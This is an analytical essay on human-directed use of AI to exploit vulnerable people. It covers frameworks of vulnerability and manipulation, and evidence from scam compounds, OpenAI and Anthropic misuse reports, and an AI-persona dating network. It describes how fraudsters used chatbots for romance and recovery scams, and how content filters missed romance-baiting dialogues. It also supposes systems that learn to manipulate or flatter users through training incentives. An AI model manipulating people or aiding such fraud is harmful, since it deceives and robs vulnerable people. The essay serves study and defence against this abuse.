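# Is AI already used to exploit vulnerable people? Human-directed use and the evidence for it

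## What the claim says and what has to be shown

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write letters, keep up conversations, imitate voices and choose which advertisement a person sees. Some people use these abilities to deceive or pressure others and take their money, and the targets are often lonely, old, ill, grieving, in debt or addicted. In many cases the tool is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation and follow written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes possible harms from AI manipulation, ranging from the exploitation of individuals to a general loss of trust.

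The claim that people already use AI to exploit vulnerable people has several parts, and a case that proves one may leave another open. An invented case makes the parts easier to see. Ruth is seventy-four, and her husband died in March. A man who searches death notices for recent widows finds her name and asks a chatbot for a warm letter from a retired engineer who has lost his own wife. Ruth writes back. The engineer is a persona, an invented identity that the man presents as real. After five weeks of letters, the engineer says he needs $6,000 for a hospital bill abroad, and Ruth sends it.

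To call this the exploitation of a vulnerable person with AI, an accuser has to show four things:

1. Somebody used an AI system.
2. A person directed that system at Ruth, or at people like her.
3. Ruth's vulnerability was the lever, meaning that the letters worked on her through it.
4. Ruth came to harm, or the man gained.

Any of these can fail while the rest hold. If the man copied his letters from a file he bought from another fraudster, Ruth has lost just as much, but to an ordinary romance fraud. If a bereavement charity's chatbot began asking her for money and nobody at the charity wanted it to, no person directed the exploitation. If the man sent one identical letter to every address in town, Ruth's grief may explain why she answered, but he did not target it. If she threw the letter away, he tried to exploit her but she did not become a victim.

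### Vulnerability, and whether everyone has it

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, accept that all humans are vulnerable because they can be hurt and depend on others, but they argue that the concept is morally useful only when it also identifies people who are more than ordinarily vulnerable. They sort vulnerability by its source into three overlapping kinds. Inherent vulnerability comes from the body and from dependence on others, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, and may pass or last. A family that loses its home in a flood recovers quickly if it has insurance and government help, but may never recover if it has neither. Pathogenic vulnerability arises when an abusive relationship or a misguided attempt to help makes a person more vulnerable. One of their examples is the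 sexual abuse of people with cognitive disabilities by their carers.

Ruth's age is an inherent vulnerability, and her bereavement is a situational one. If the engineer also persuades her to stop discussing money with her daughter, he adds a pathogenic vulnerability. In any fraud that runs for months, the victim may therefore be much easier to influence by the time they pay than when they answered the first letter.

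Situational vulnerability also affects people whom few would consider vulnerable. AI-enhanced scams exploit short-term conditions such as travel as well as structural ones such as precarious employment, according to a report on automated fraud quoted by the security writer Schneier (2025) in *Use of Generative AI in Scams*.

For judging cases, vulnerability means a trait or circumstance, such as age, illness, grief, loneliness, debt or addiction, that makes a person easier to influence against their own interest. Membership of a group is weak evidence of it. Rogers and her co-authors report a long-running complaint in research ethics that labelling whole populations as vulnerable misses vulnerable people outside those populations and treats capable people within them as helpless. Similarly, a figure showing that many victims of some fraud are over seventy does not show that anyone used their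 age to influence them.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) counts common reasoning biases, and even the lack of perfect information, as vulnerabilities that a manipulator can exploit. That would include an accounts clerk who transfers money because a caller using the cloned voice of her managing director tells her to. On that usage every deceived person is vulnerable, so any successful lie would establish the third of the four things to be shown. However, the article also separates the vulnerabilities that all human beings share from those that come from a person's social position or history. It says that television advertising often plays on the shared ones, while online manipulation targets weaknesses specific to the individual.

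The narrower usage is better here. Rogers and her co-authors warn that the "everyone is vulnerable" approach makes the response to particular vulnerabilities less precise, and it would do the same to the evidence. The clerk is the victim of a fraud that used AI, but deference to a boss does not by itself make her vulnerable in the narrower sense. Her case would count if she were on probation or her visa depended on the job, and the caller knew this and used it to pressure her. This rule excludes some very expensive frauds, which are good evidence that people use AI to deceive but little evidence of whether they target vulnerable people with it.

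### Exploitation and manipulation

*Exploitation* (Wertheimer and Zwolinski, 2001), an encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of the subject, defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of others. The later revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), adds that the exploiter uses another person's vulnerability for their own benefit. This benefit separates exploitation from abuse. Someone who uses a chatbot to torment widows for no gain abuses them but does not exploit them. The gain need not be a net one, so a fraudster who spends more on software than he takes from his victim has still exploited her. Philosophers have not settled whether an attempt that yields nothing counts. The entry's test case is a sweatshop owner who works his employees ruthlessly and then finds that their product is worthless.

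Wertheimer noted that some exploitation seems to leave both sides better off. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is far better off than if the seller had never come by, yet most people think the seller took unfair advantage. The usual explanation is that the hiker ends up worse off than under a fair deal. In the case of Ruth and the engineer, the harm is clear without that comparison, since she is $6,000 poorer and got nothing she was promised. But suppose a companion app charges her $300 a month and she is less lonely with it than without it. She may still be a victim of exploitation, but showing this requires saying what fair terms would have been. The fourth requirement is therefore worded "harm or gain", so a case can qualify even if the target is, on balance, no worse off than if she had been left alone.

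Manipulation is hidden influence on how a person decides. Susser and his co-authors place it between persuasion and coercion. Persuasion, in their narrow sense, openly offers a person reasons or incentives and leaves the choice with them. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, and they know it. Lying is the obvious way to manipulate someone, but a true statement can also work, as when a manipulator mentions an old source of guilt at the right moment.

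The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an objection to the hiddenness condition, which is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure commonly count as manipulation but are rather hard to miss. Susser and his co-authors reply that a person who sees the pressure and gives in has either been coerced or has acted on bad reasons. That reply is not fully convincing. If the engineer writes that he will die alone because Ruth hesitated, she may see exactly what he is doing and pay anyway, and it would be odd to deny that he manipulated her. The encyclopedia also describes a revision by the philosopher Radim Belohrad, which requires the intention to be hidden but not the influence. Ruth's case meets this revised condition because she notices the guilt but cannot see that the man wants her money.

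Manipulation can be defined in a way that avoids the dispute, as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment rather than by giving them reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. Harmful manipulation is still hard to distinguish from legitimate influence in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers disagree about how to do so.

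Exploitation and manipulation can each occur without the other. The water seller exploits without manipulating, and so does a blackmailer who openly threatens to publish a teenager's photographs. Friends manipulate a drinker without exploiting him if they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, hoping he will see them and stay sober. So AI-assisted exploitation need not involve manipulation, though most frauds do.

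Susser and his co-authors call manipulation a success concept, meaning that it has happened only if the target's decision-making was affected. Because that is hard to establish from outside, they prefer to study manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A record of the man's instructions to the chatbot would prove a manipulative practice, but proving that it worked would require Ruth's side of the story.

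### Four degrees of human direction

Definitions of AI manipulation often treat the AI system as the actor. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines it as an AI system covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. This definition covers both a fraudster's chatbot and a chatbot that nobody told to steer anyone, so it can't be used to tell who, if anyone, is behind the steering. Separating cases by how much a person decided helps answer that question.

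| Degree of direction | What a person decides | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Message by message | Whether to send each AI-written text | The man reads each letter and emails it himself |
| By instruction | Whom to approach, as which persona, and for what | The chatbot writes to Ruth alone for five weeks, following a page of orders |
| By goal | Only a result, such as sales or time on the app | A company rewards its grief-support app for keeping subscribers, and the app learns to mention Ruth's husband whenever she tries to cancel |
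| Unsought | Nothing about influencing anyone | A general assistant flatters Ruth into relying on it, a habit left over from its training |

The first two rows are *directed use*, in which a person decides to influence others and uses an AI system to do it. A man who has a chatbot handle the whole correspondence is still directing it, because he made that decision. In one respect he is easier to convict than a man who sends each letter himself, because he had to write down what he wanted.

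The last row is *undirected exploitation*, in which a system comes to exploit people through its training or optimisation although nobody asked for that. It counts as exploitation only if somebody gains unfairly from it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. A model that learns from human writing also learns from the manipulation in it, and a model rewarded for clicks or approval may learn to manipulate people because that brings more reward. Chatbots that learn to exploit their users in this way are a separate problem, with different evidence and remedies.

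Direction by goal is the hard case, and the four axes along which Carroll and his co-authors analyse manipulation show why. An *incentive* exists when some behaviour increases a system's reward in training. For example, a video recommender rewarded for viewing time could gain by drawing people into a long series they feel unable to abandon. *Intent*, as they use the word for machines, is present when one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour serves an objective, which separates a systematic pattern from an accident. *Covertness* is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them. *Harm*, on one account they discuss, means that the person would have been better off on balance without the action.

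All four can hold for the grief-support app even if nobody wanted Ruth to be exploited. The company created the incentive when it chose to reward retention, and everything after that concerns only the app or Ruth.

Two things can make exploitation human-directed even when the person did not choose the method. One is a goal that hardly anyone could reach by decent means. A man who tells an AI agent to get money out of forty named widows, with nothing to sell them, has set only a goal, but he can hardly claim to be surprised by the method. Carroll and his co-authors cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate. It is enough that they intend an aim and are reckless about how to reach it. An honest sales target is different because a seller can also meet it with good products and fair prices.

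The other is knowledge. Suppose the company learns from its own figures in June that the app keeps subscribers mainly by influencing recently bereaved people, and it leaves the setting alone because revenue is up. From that point the use is directed, because a person has decided that the influence should continue. The product itself has not changed since January, when the effect was undirected.

Carroll and his co-authors report a test of intent for AI systems that one of them, Henry Ashton, modelled on criminal law. A system intended a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. These conditions are hard to check for an AI system because nobody can easily tell what a model foresees. They are easier to apply to a company. In the case of June, one would have to show that the company could have changed the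 setting, that it measured the effect, that someone read the measurement, and that the company made money from the effect.

A company that never checked whether its product influences people through a vulnerability such as grief is harder to classify. On the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson's account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation, an exploiter gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person. This account includes careless firms, and it may well be right to blame them. But a careless firm hasn't decided to influence anyone through their grief, so its conduct isn't directed use unless it avoided checking on purpose. Ordinary product work can also be hard to classify. Carroll and his colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning might push a system toward manipulative strategies that raise profits,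 even if each round optimises only a short-term measure. Someone chooses the best-performing version each time, but may see only that the measure improved.

We also need to ask which person is directing the AI. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) separates people who turn their own AI agents on others from outsiders who hijack somebody else's agent, and both from advertisers, platform operators and developers who shape an agent through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. If Ruth's app steers her to a bad loan, the lender may have made that decision rather than the company that built the app. The paper also shows why reading the app's messages will not always settle this. The same message telling a person to stand up may serve them if the agent sends it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, or exploit them if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's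 compliance rule.

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI that exploits vulnerabilities, but a case can be directed use without meeting the Act's legal definition.

### Three claims that need different proof

If a court established all four things about Ruth, her case alone would prove the *occurrence claim*, which is that directed use happens at all. The four parts of the proof have to come from the same case. A chat log from one fraudster and a bank statement from another fraudster's victim do not combine into a proof, and neither do fifty stories that all lack the same part.

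A *prevalence claim* is about how often directed use happens or how many people it reaches. Ruth's case shows only that the number is not zero. Anything more requires a count and a clear statement of what is being counted. If the man's chatbot wrote to 10,000 widows, 200 answered, and three paid, then "AI fraud reached 10,000 widows" and "AI fraud robbed three widows" are both true. We also need to know what the count leaves out, such as widows who never realised or never told anyone. A claim about shares requires the total as well, because three victims would be a large share of a year's romance fraud in a small town but a negligible share in a country.

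An *added-effect claim* says how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. The facts about Ruth's case are not enough to support one, because we also need to know what would have happened without AI. If the man writes well and would have sent her much the same letters himself, AI added nothing to her loss, even though he used it throughout. It may still have added to the total harm. With the hours he saved, he could write to Margaret, whom he would otherwise never have reached. Her $4,000 loss is an added effect unless another fraudster would have taken the money instead.

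The size of the effect therefore depends on the comparison. One can compare the man using a chatbot with the same man writing alone, the same man using a hired writer, or no fraud at all. The last comparison measures the harm of the fraud, not of the AI. Carroll and his co-authors face the same problem with recommender systems, because it is unclear whether having no recommender means random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all.

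The man can have wronged Ruth by using an AI system even if it made no difference to what she lost. Susser and his co-authors consider the objection that a manipulated person might have done the same thing anyway. They answer that manipulation interferes with how people make up their minds, whatever they end up choosing. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. Even if that is right, the man can still have wronged Ruth. Conversely, an experiment could show that chatbots get more money out of people than human writers do, even if no fraudster had yet tried one.

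## Romance and investment fraud from Southeast Asian scam compounds

Some of the best-documented romance and investment frauds come from scam compounds, guarded complexes where crime syndicates house workers who message strangers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Wu (2026), in *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people*, describes one that the Thai military says covers about 197 acres. Fortune (2025) reports that hundreds of thousands of people are forced to do this work for 12 to 16 hours a day.

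The scam compounds' typical fraud combines a fake romance or friendship with a fake investment. It is commonly called "pig butchering", but Gressel and colleagues call it *romance-baiting* because they think that name dehumanises the victims.

### From a wrong number to an empty account

The fraud has three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker. In messages that Gressel and colleagues obtained from victims, the hook is a text from "Nicole", who asks whether she has reached Mary and apologises when she hasn't. The line is weeks of small talk, in which the scammer reminds the target to eat lunch on time, asks about his dream in life and says she hopes he is her "Mr. Right". In the sinker stage, a victim writes that he has deposited 80,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and can't afford the last 40,000, then gets no reply to his next message, "hello?".

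To find targets, workers set up profiles with bought identity documents and message people in bulk. They ask promising targets to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy, where the original platform can no longer detect the fraud. A Chinese trafficking victim who worked in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, said workers also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps as a sign of serious intentions, when the real reason was that the workers' own accounts on those apps would soon change.

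During the line stage the worker writes every day, mirrors the target's interests and values, and tells an invented life story. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. Few men would ask about that trade in detail, and she seemed not to need their money. The worker gradually brings up investing, as advice from someone who has done well.

Once the target trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to senior staff, who bring the target onto a fake trading platform. (One worker had heard that a copy of such a platform, including source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site.) The platform displays gains, and the target can often withdraw a small sum at first. The staff then press the target for larger deposits. When the target tries to withdraw the rest, the staff invent fees, frozen accounts and system errors until the target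 runs out of money or gives up. Losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Cautious people can still fall for these scams. One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest for a long time. The scammer praised the victim's caution and apologised for any discomfort. He then asked for help managing his own account, said earning just a little would be fine, and began to describe the life they would build together.

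### Whom the workers keep

The line stage takes weeks of a worker's time, so workers try to drop unpromising targets early. According to Gressel and colleagues, they screen for money, which they infer from a target's job, lifestyle and assets, and for susceptibility to manipulation. Signs of susceptibility include loneliness, eagerness for connection, responsiveness and low scepticism. Workers drop people who have little money, answer rarely, keep doubting or fail to warm to the persona. A Malaysian trafficking victim said workers had to learn a target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue.

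If compounds keep lonely people and drop others, they select for vulnerability, which is strong evidence that they exploit it. The evidence that they do this is good, but weaker than the evidence that they select for money. Gressel and colleagues support their list of signs with an earlier study of who falls for such frauds. The Malaysian worker's list does not include loneliness, although family background and daily schedule would reveal a lot about it. The tactics that the researchers extracted from a scammers' playbook are more direct evidence. They include mapping the target's routine in order to write when the target is most vulnerable, and inventing a tragic past to deepen the bond.

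At first contact, workers seem to look mostly for people with money or for anyone they can reach, and the targets described in two 2025 reports are not obviously vulnerable. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, apparently in Cambodia, that typically approached men over 40, often in the medical professions, by replying to their posts about golf. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan, recalls four months in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, where he wrote to American estate agents he found through their advertisements on property websites.

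Traffickers brought Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian, to another compound in Myanmar, where he targeted far more people. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean called Ella, under orders to make each target fall in love within four days. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that he smuggled out records of some 50,000 people targeted in one month, from at least 17 countries. That is nearly 1,700 a day, but he said he chatted with just over 100 people on a typical shift, so most of the 50,000 probably received little more than a greeting. One of his targets was a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, though this doesn't show that anyone chose him because he was widowed.

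Vulnerable people thus seem to be selected mainly after the first reply, when lonely people keep answering and others stop or the worker loses interest in them. The worker then makes the remaining targets more vulnerable. Someone who has deleted the dating apps and talks mostly to "Ella" has fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

### What the insiders reported

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. In late 2024 the researchers added questions about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty of them described instructions to reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Managers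 feared government surveillance, so they told workers to avoid Chinese models.

The researchers call a practice routine if at least 75% of these interviews support it, and emerging if fewer than 35% do.

| Use of a language model | How common | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Routine | Pastes in a rough draft and asks for a style, such as "upper-class professional" |
| Translation | Routine | Writes to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French or Italian |
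| Drafting replies | Routine | Pastes in the target's latest messages, or the whole chat, and asks for an answer |
| Varied greetings | Emerging | Generates many versions of the "wrong number" text |
| Prompt libraries | Emerging | Uses prompts that managers hand out because they have worked before |
| Parallel chats | Emerging | Answers several targets at once with generated replies |

Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for brief video calls. One worker described an office laptop that let a team of men share a single persona.

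The study's best-known figure is that 87% of the staff in one Myanmar division of about 300 people worked on the hook and line stages, which consist of scripted conversation. That is around 260 people doing work that a chatbot might take over. The researchers pieced this together from insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims sketched, and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. The figure doesn't mean that AI did 87% of the work, and other compounds may divide their labour differently.

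No insider reported a chatbot that ran the whole line stage or the entire fraud. Some compounds used bots to send greetings, and people took over when a target replied. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than model access. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025 and may no longer hold, since the price of model access has been falling. Syndicates gave the last stage to their most skilled people because a mistake there could waste weeks of work, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep running it.

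The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts (purposive sampling), and accepted only those who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to talk. For safety, they made no recordings and relied on field notes written during and just after each conversation, with names and identifying details changed. They have not released the transcripts. Two of the researchers separately coded a shared subset of the interviews and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that they read the notes in the same way, but not that the notes are complete or that the insiders told the truth. The paper also has small inconsistencies, such as the main text saying that all 145 insiders described the hand-over to senior staff, while an appendix says 127 reported systematic hand-overs.

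The result of 34 out of 34 isn't a reliable estimate of the share of compound workers who use ChatGPT. In a random sample, it would put the true share above about 91% with 95% confidence, since 0.916 to the power of 34 is about 0.05. But these 34 were people whom charities and contacts could reach, and if several worked for the same company, they were partly describing the same office. The interviews are much better evidence that the practice exists and isn't rare than of its exact share.

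Three former forced workers gave Reuters similar accounts. Okindo said that many of the hundreds of workers in his room used a free version of ChatGPT, and that it helped him pass as a Texas rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer. When an estate agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, Okindo copied the question into the chatbot and sent back its answer. A Burmese man from a different compound said that he could woo dozens of targets at a time with AI-generated poems and flirtatious messages. Reuters could not verify Okindo's full account, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and about a dozen other forced workers had given Reuters accounts that matched his in outline.

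### What OpenAI found in its records

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sees the same trade through provider records, meaning the prompts, outputs and account data that its users generate. It divides scammers' work into the *ping* (cold contact), the *zing* (stirring up emotion) and the *sting* (taking the money). These are close to hook, line and sinker, but they also fit quick frauds in which the first message already plays on the target's emotions.

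The network that wrote to golfing doctors used AI mostly to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes its operators asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman. They supplied her name, schooling, job and hobbies, and usually mentioned that she dabbled in online investment. Many attempts failed, and OpenAI found conversations in which the target called it a scam or asked the sender to go away.

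OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, Operation "Date Bait". This network, very likely in Cambodia, advertised an invented dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men, targeting them by interests such as golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisement led to an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and sent the man on to the messaging app Telegram. There, he received both automated messages and messages from human operators using ChatGPT. The receptionist persona built trust and passed him to a "mentor", who pressed him to complete "missions" that required increasingly large payments. These were for a VIP card, a hotel deposit, or support for a "chosen girl" in a competition.

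The scammers called the final payment the "kill". They had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and an estimated "kill value", the sum they hoped to take at the end. When they thought a man had paid all he could, they blocked him and closed the case. These reports are unusually good evidence of human direction, because they show people planning how much to take from a named individual. They are much weaker evidence of vulnerability, because the advertisements selected for expensive tastes and the kill value estimated what a man would pay.

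Operation "False Witness", from the same report, shows vulnerability more clearly because its targets had already lost money to fraud. The scammers used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers at six or more fake firms, and as officials of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, who could recover the stolen money. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had everything back, then asked for deposits, consultation fees and a 15% "service fee". They also generated fake bar association cards, and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. An offer to recover stolen money appeals mainly to people who have had money stolen, so the scam itself selects for people with a recent loss. The FBI has issued a public alert about this scam, and its officials warned that it exploits the emotional state of fraud victims, particularly elderly ones.

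The third case comes from the area of Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that ran investment, romance and gambling frauds and impersonated police forces to collect invented fines. Its operators used dating personas to build trust before they brought up cryptocurrency or gold. They switched between types of fraud as it suited them, so a count of "romance scams" alone would miss some of the frauds in which they used false affection.

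The scammers' own inputs suggest that Date Bait was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, that False Witness took thousands of dollars from individual victims, and that the Poipet network had contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands. OpenAI could not verify any of these figures, and workers with quotas have every reason to exaggerate in reports to their bosses. OpenAI nevertheless describes Date Bait as likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. That is a stronger claim than that it was talking to hundreds of targets, and it is best read as an estimate.

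The records also cover only the networks that OpenAI detected. Romance-baiting is hard to detect because most of its messages are friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues, and none of the filters correctly flagged any of them, though Meta's caught 97.6% of the tax-scam dialogues in the same test. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but for the wrong reasons. For example, it classified a teasing remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI has other ways of finding scammers (a lead from WhatsApp started the Poipet investigation), but nobody can infer from its bans how many networks it has missed.

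### Why agreement between the two adds strength

The interviews and the provider records are open to different errors. Insiders may misremember, shift blame onto their bosses or say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, but none of this changes the record of what someone typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI may mistake a novelist for a fraudster and can't see what happens after a message leaves its system, whereas a worker who sent the messages knows whether the romance was fake and what happened next.

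Combining the two kinds of source helps most when they are independent. Suppose each would support a false claim one time in ten. Both would do so only one time in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but still one time in ten if one source merely repeats the other.

The dates help to check this. Gressel and colleagues told OpenAI and other companies about their findings in August 2025, which may have influenced the investigations OpenAI published in 2026 but can't have influenced its February 2025 report on the Cambodian network. In the other direction, an AI specialist at one syndicate told the researchers in November 2024 that his group used language models to write realistic replies and keep targets engaged. That was three months before OpenAI published its first account of disrupting a scam. The two sources also agree on details that someone would be unlikely to guess. In both, operators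 paste a target's messages into a language model and ask it to reply as the persona, and a junior persona warms the target up for a more senior one.

A third kind of evidence comes from software. In *Deceptive by Design* (2026), Di Girolamo of C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that analyses security data, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had described using. One tool, KT Smart Translation, includes a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that remembers facts about a profession and suggests replies in that role. Another, SCRM Champion, lets a user write on 15 platforms from one screen and drafts automatic replies with OpenAI's models. The code shows what a worker could do with these tools, but not what anyone did with them. Encryption also kept Di Girolamo from identifying every model in SCRM Champion. The software has legitimate uses as well, as Associated Press'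 *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* notes.

C4ADS and the Associated Press worked together, so their findings count as one source. The Associated Press gave OpenAI information from its investigation, and OpenAI then identified and banned three accounts that had used its models to support scams. This was a direct check on the reporters' evidence, because the company's records concern the same accounts.

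Agreement about a practice still doesn't establish all four parts of the proof in any single case. False Witness comes closest among OpenAI's networks. The records establish the AI use and the direction, and the nature of the offer establishes the vulnerability. The evidence of harm is the scammers' own figures and the alerts from the FBI and one of the impersonated law firms, which would be unlikely if nobody had lost anything. Okindo's testimony covers all four parts, but it is one person's account. He told Reuters that approaches he improvised with ChatGPT sometimes persuaded people who had already lost money to fraud to lose more. The claim that such exploitation occurs would be false only if he, 34 other insiders and OpenAI's investigators were all wrong in much the same way, which is hard to believe.

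### The objection that AI only translated

Much of the evidence supports the view that AI contributed little to these scams, and that people invented the personas, wrote the scripts and chose the victims, using ChatGPT only as a language aid. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes most scammer interactions with ChatGPT as relatively simple tasks such as translation, and says that the networks mainly fitted AI into existing methods. Even in False Witness, translation was the most common use.

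Using AI to translate a scammer's messages still counts as directed use, because the system does not have to compose anything. If a worker in Myanmar uses a model to tell an American widower that she loves him, she has used AI to deceive him, even if she thought of the words herself. For some workers, translation also made the conversation possible. One told Gressel and colleagues, "I do not speak a single word English". The same worker preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones, which makes the translation partly persuasion.

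Scammers used AI for more than translation. Using it to draft replies from the chat history was routine among the 34 insiders. One Cambodian network had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and then carry on conversations in their voices. Another invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen investors, some keen and some hesitant, seemed to be discussing their trades. The scammers had invented the whole discussion and translated it from Chinese in a single block. In Date Bait, a chatbot handled the first conversation with each man on its own.

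The sceptic has a stronger case against the added-effect claim. Romance fraud is much older than chatbots, and a syndicate without them could have hired bilingual workers or used an ordinary translation program. OpenAI itself judges that how a scam reaches people matters a good deal to its success, regardless of how much AI the scammers use. The Associated Press reports that scammers who bought the two sets of software took in tens of millions of dollars, but that total covers all their methods, and nobody knows what they would have taken without the tools. The insiders' belief that AI made their messages more convincing is some evidence of an added effect, but a test would have to compare AI with human workers. Gressel and colleagues also made that comparison, in a week-long experiment on trust.

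### Who directs a captive's chatbot

Many of the people typing these prompts did not choose to work in the compounds. Okindo was struggling to find work when a recruitment agency in Kenya promised him a customer service job in Bangkok. He says he was abducted at the airport. The bosses in the compound expected at least two estate agents a day to make a deposit, and they beat workers who missed their targets or shocked them with electric batons. Another worker told Gressel and colleagues about a bill for "breathing seaside air", and one said his family had paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar.

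In Okindo's case, the bosses decided to influence others. They set the targets and supplied scripts that laid out a week of conversation day by day, including when to bring up cryptocurrency. Okindo chose the words of individual messages under threat of violence. The bosses therefore directed the chatbot's use through their instructions to a captive worker, and this would still be true if every worker in the room were a victim.

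The workers still made some decisions themselves. Okindo improvised approaches of his own, and some of them worked. The threats he faced may lessen his guilt, but people still directed how the AI was used. Some workers are there voluntarily, according to Di Girolamo, and good performers could hope for promotion to team leader, with better pay. One Date Bait user asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". A captive's prompt looks the same as a volunteer's, and OpenAI says it can't determine the circumstances of every individual in the Poipet network.

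Software can give bosses more control over workers. KT Smart Translation keeps the chat logs and can translate them into Chinese at any time, so a Chinese-speaking overseer can read what a worker wrote in a language that neither of them speaks. CloudSeven, from the same suite as SCRM Champion, takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and uses AI to write reports on their behaviour. SCRM Champion is advertised as analysing how a target's emotions shift during a conversation. Di Girolamo thinks managers could use this analysis to judge whether a worker is winning the target over.

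Scam networks may also use AI against their own workers. Users in the Poipet network used ChatGPT to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. The same network kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of its conversations mentioned escape attempts. If the advertisements were meant to trap workers, the network used AI to exploit job seekers as well as the targets of its romance scams. OpenAI's records don't show whether anyone who answered an advertisement was held captive.

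## A network of dating apps run on AI personas

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles a user saw were AI personas. A chatbot held most of the conversations with some help from people, the reverse of the arrangement in the scam compounds. Anthropic calls the studio GTG-15001, a label from its internal list of groups that misuse AI.

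In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas talked with at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages. That averages almost two messages a second, and at most 94 per person. Someone writing one message a minute for twelve hours a day would produce 720 a day, so the studio would have needed about 230 people to match that volume. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described had roughly 260 people working on scripted conversation.

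### How the apps worked

Suppose a user, Carl, installs one of these apps and starts swiping. The profiles include both Claude personas, with pictures from an image-editing model, and real people the studio recruited by invitation. He has no way to tell them apart. The app shows him likes and profile visitors, some of which its software made up. Matching and messaging use up an allowance, and when it runs out, Carl has to buy coins to refill it.

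If Carl matches with a persona, Claude answers him and nobody checks the replies. If he matches with a real person, that person is a gig worker, who taps one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. The studio paid these workers for each message, each video call and each time they followed a user back on social media. Their main job was to do what Claude could not, such as appear live on camera.

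A few real people can make a mostly fake app convincing. If Carl has five matches, and each has an independent three-in-four chance of being a persona, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. He asks all five for a video call, and one agrees. He now has good evidence that the app has real people on it, and the excuses from the other four are easier to believe. (The true figure could be higher or lower, because workers and personas may not have matched equally often.)

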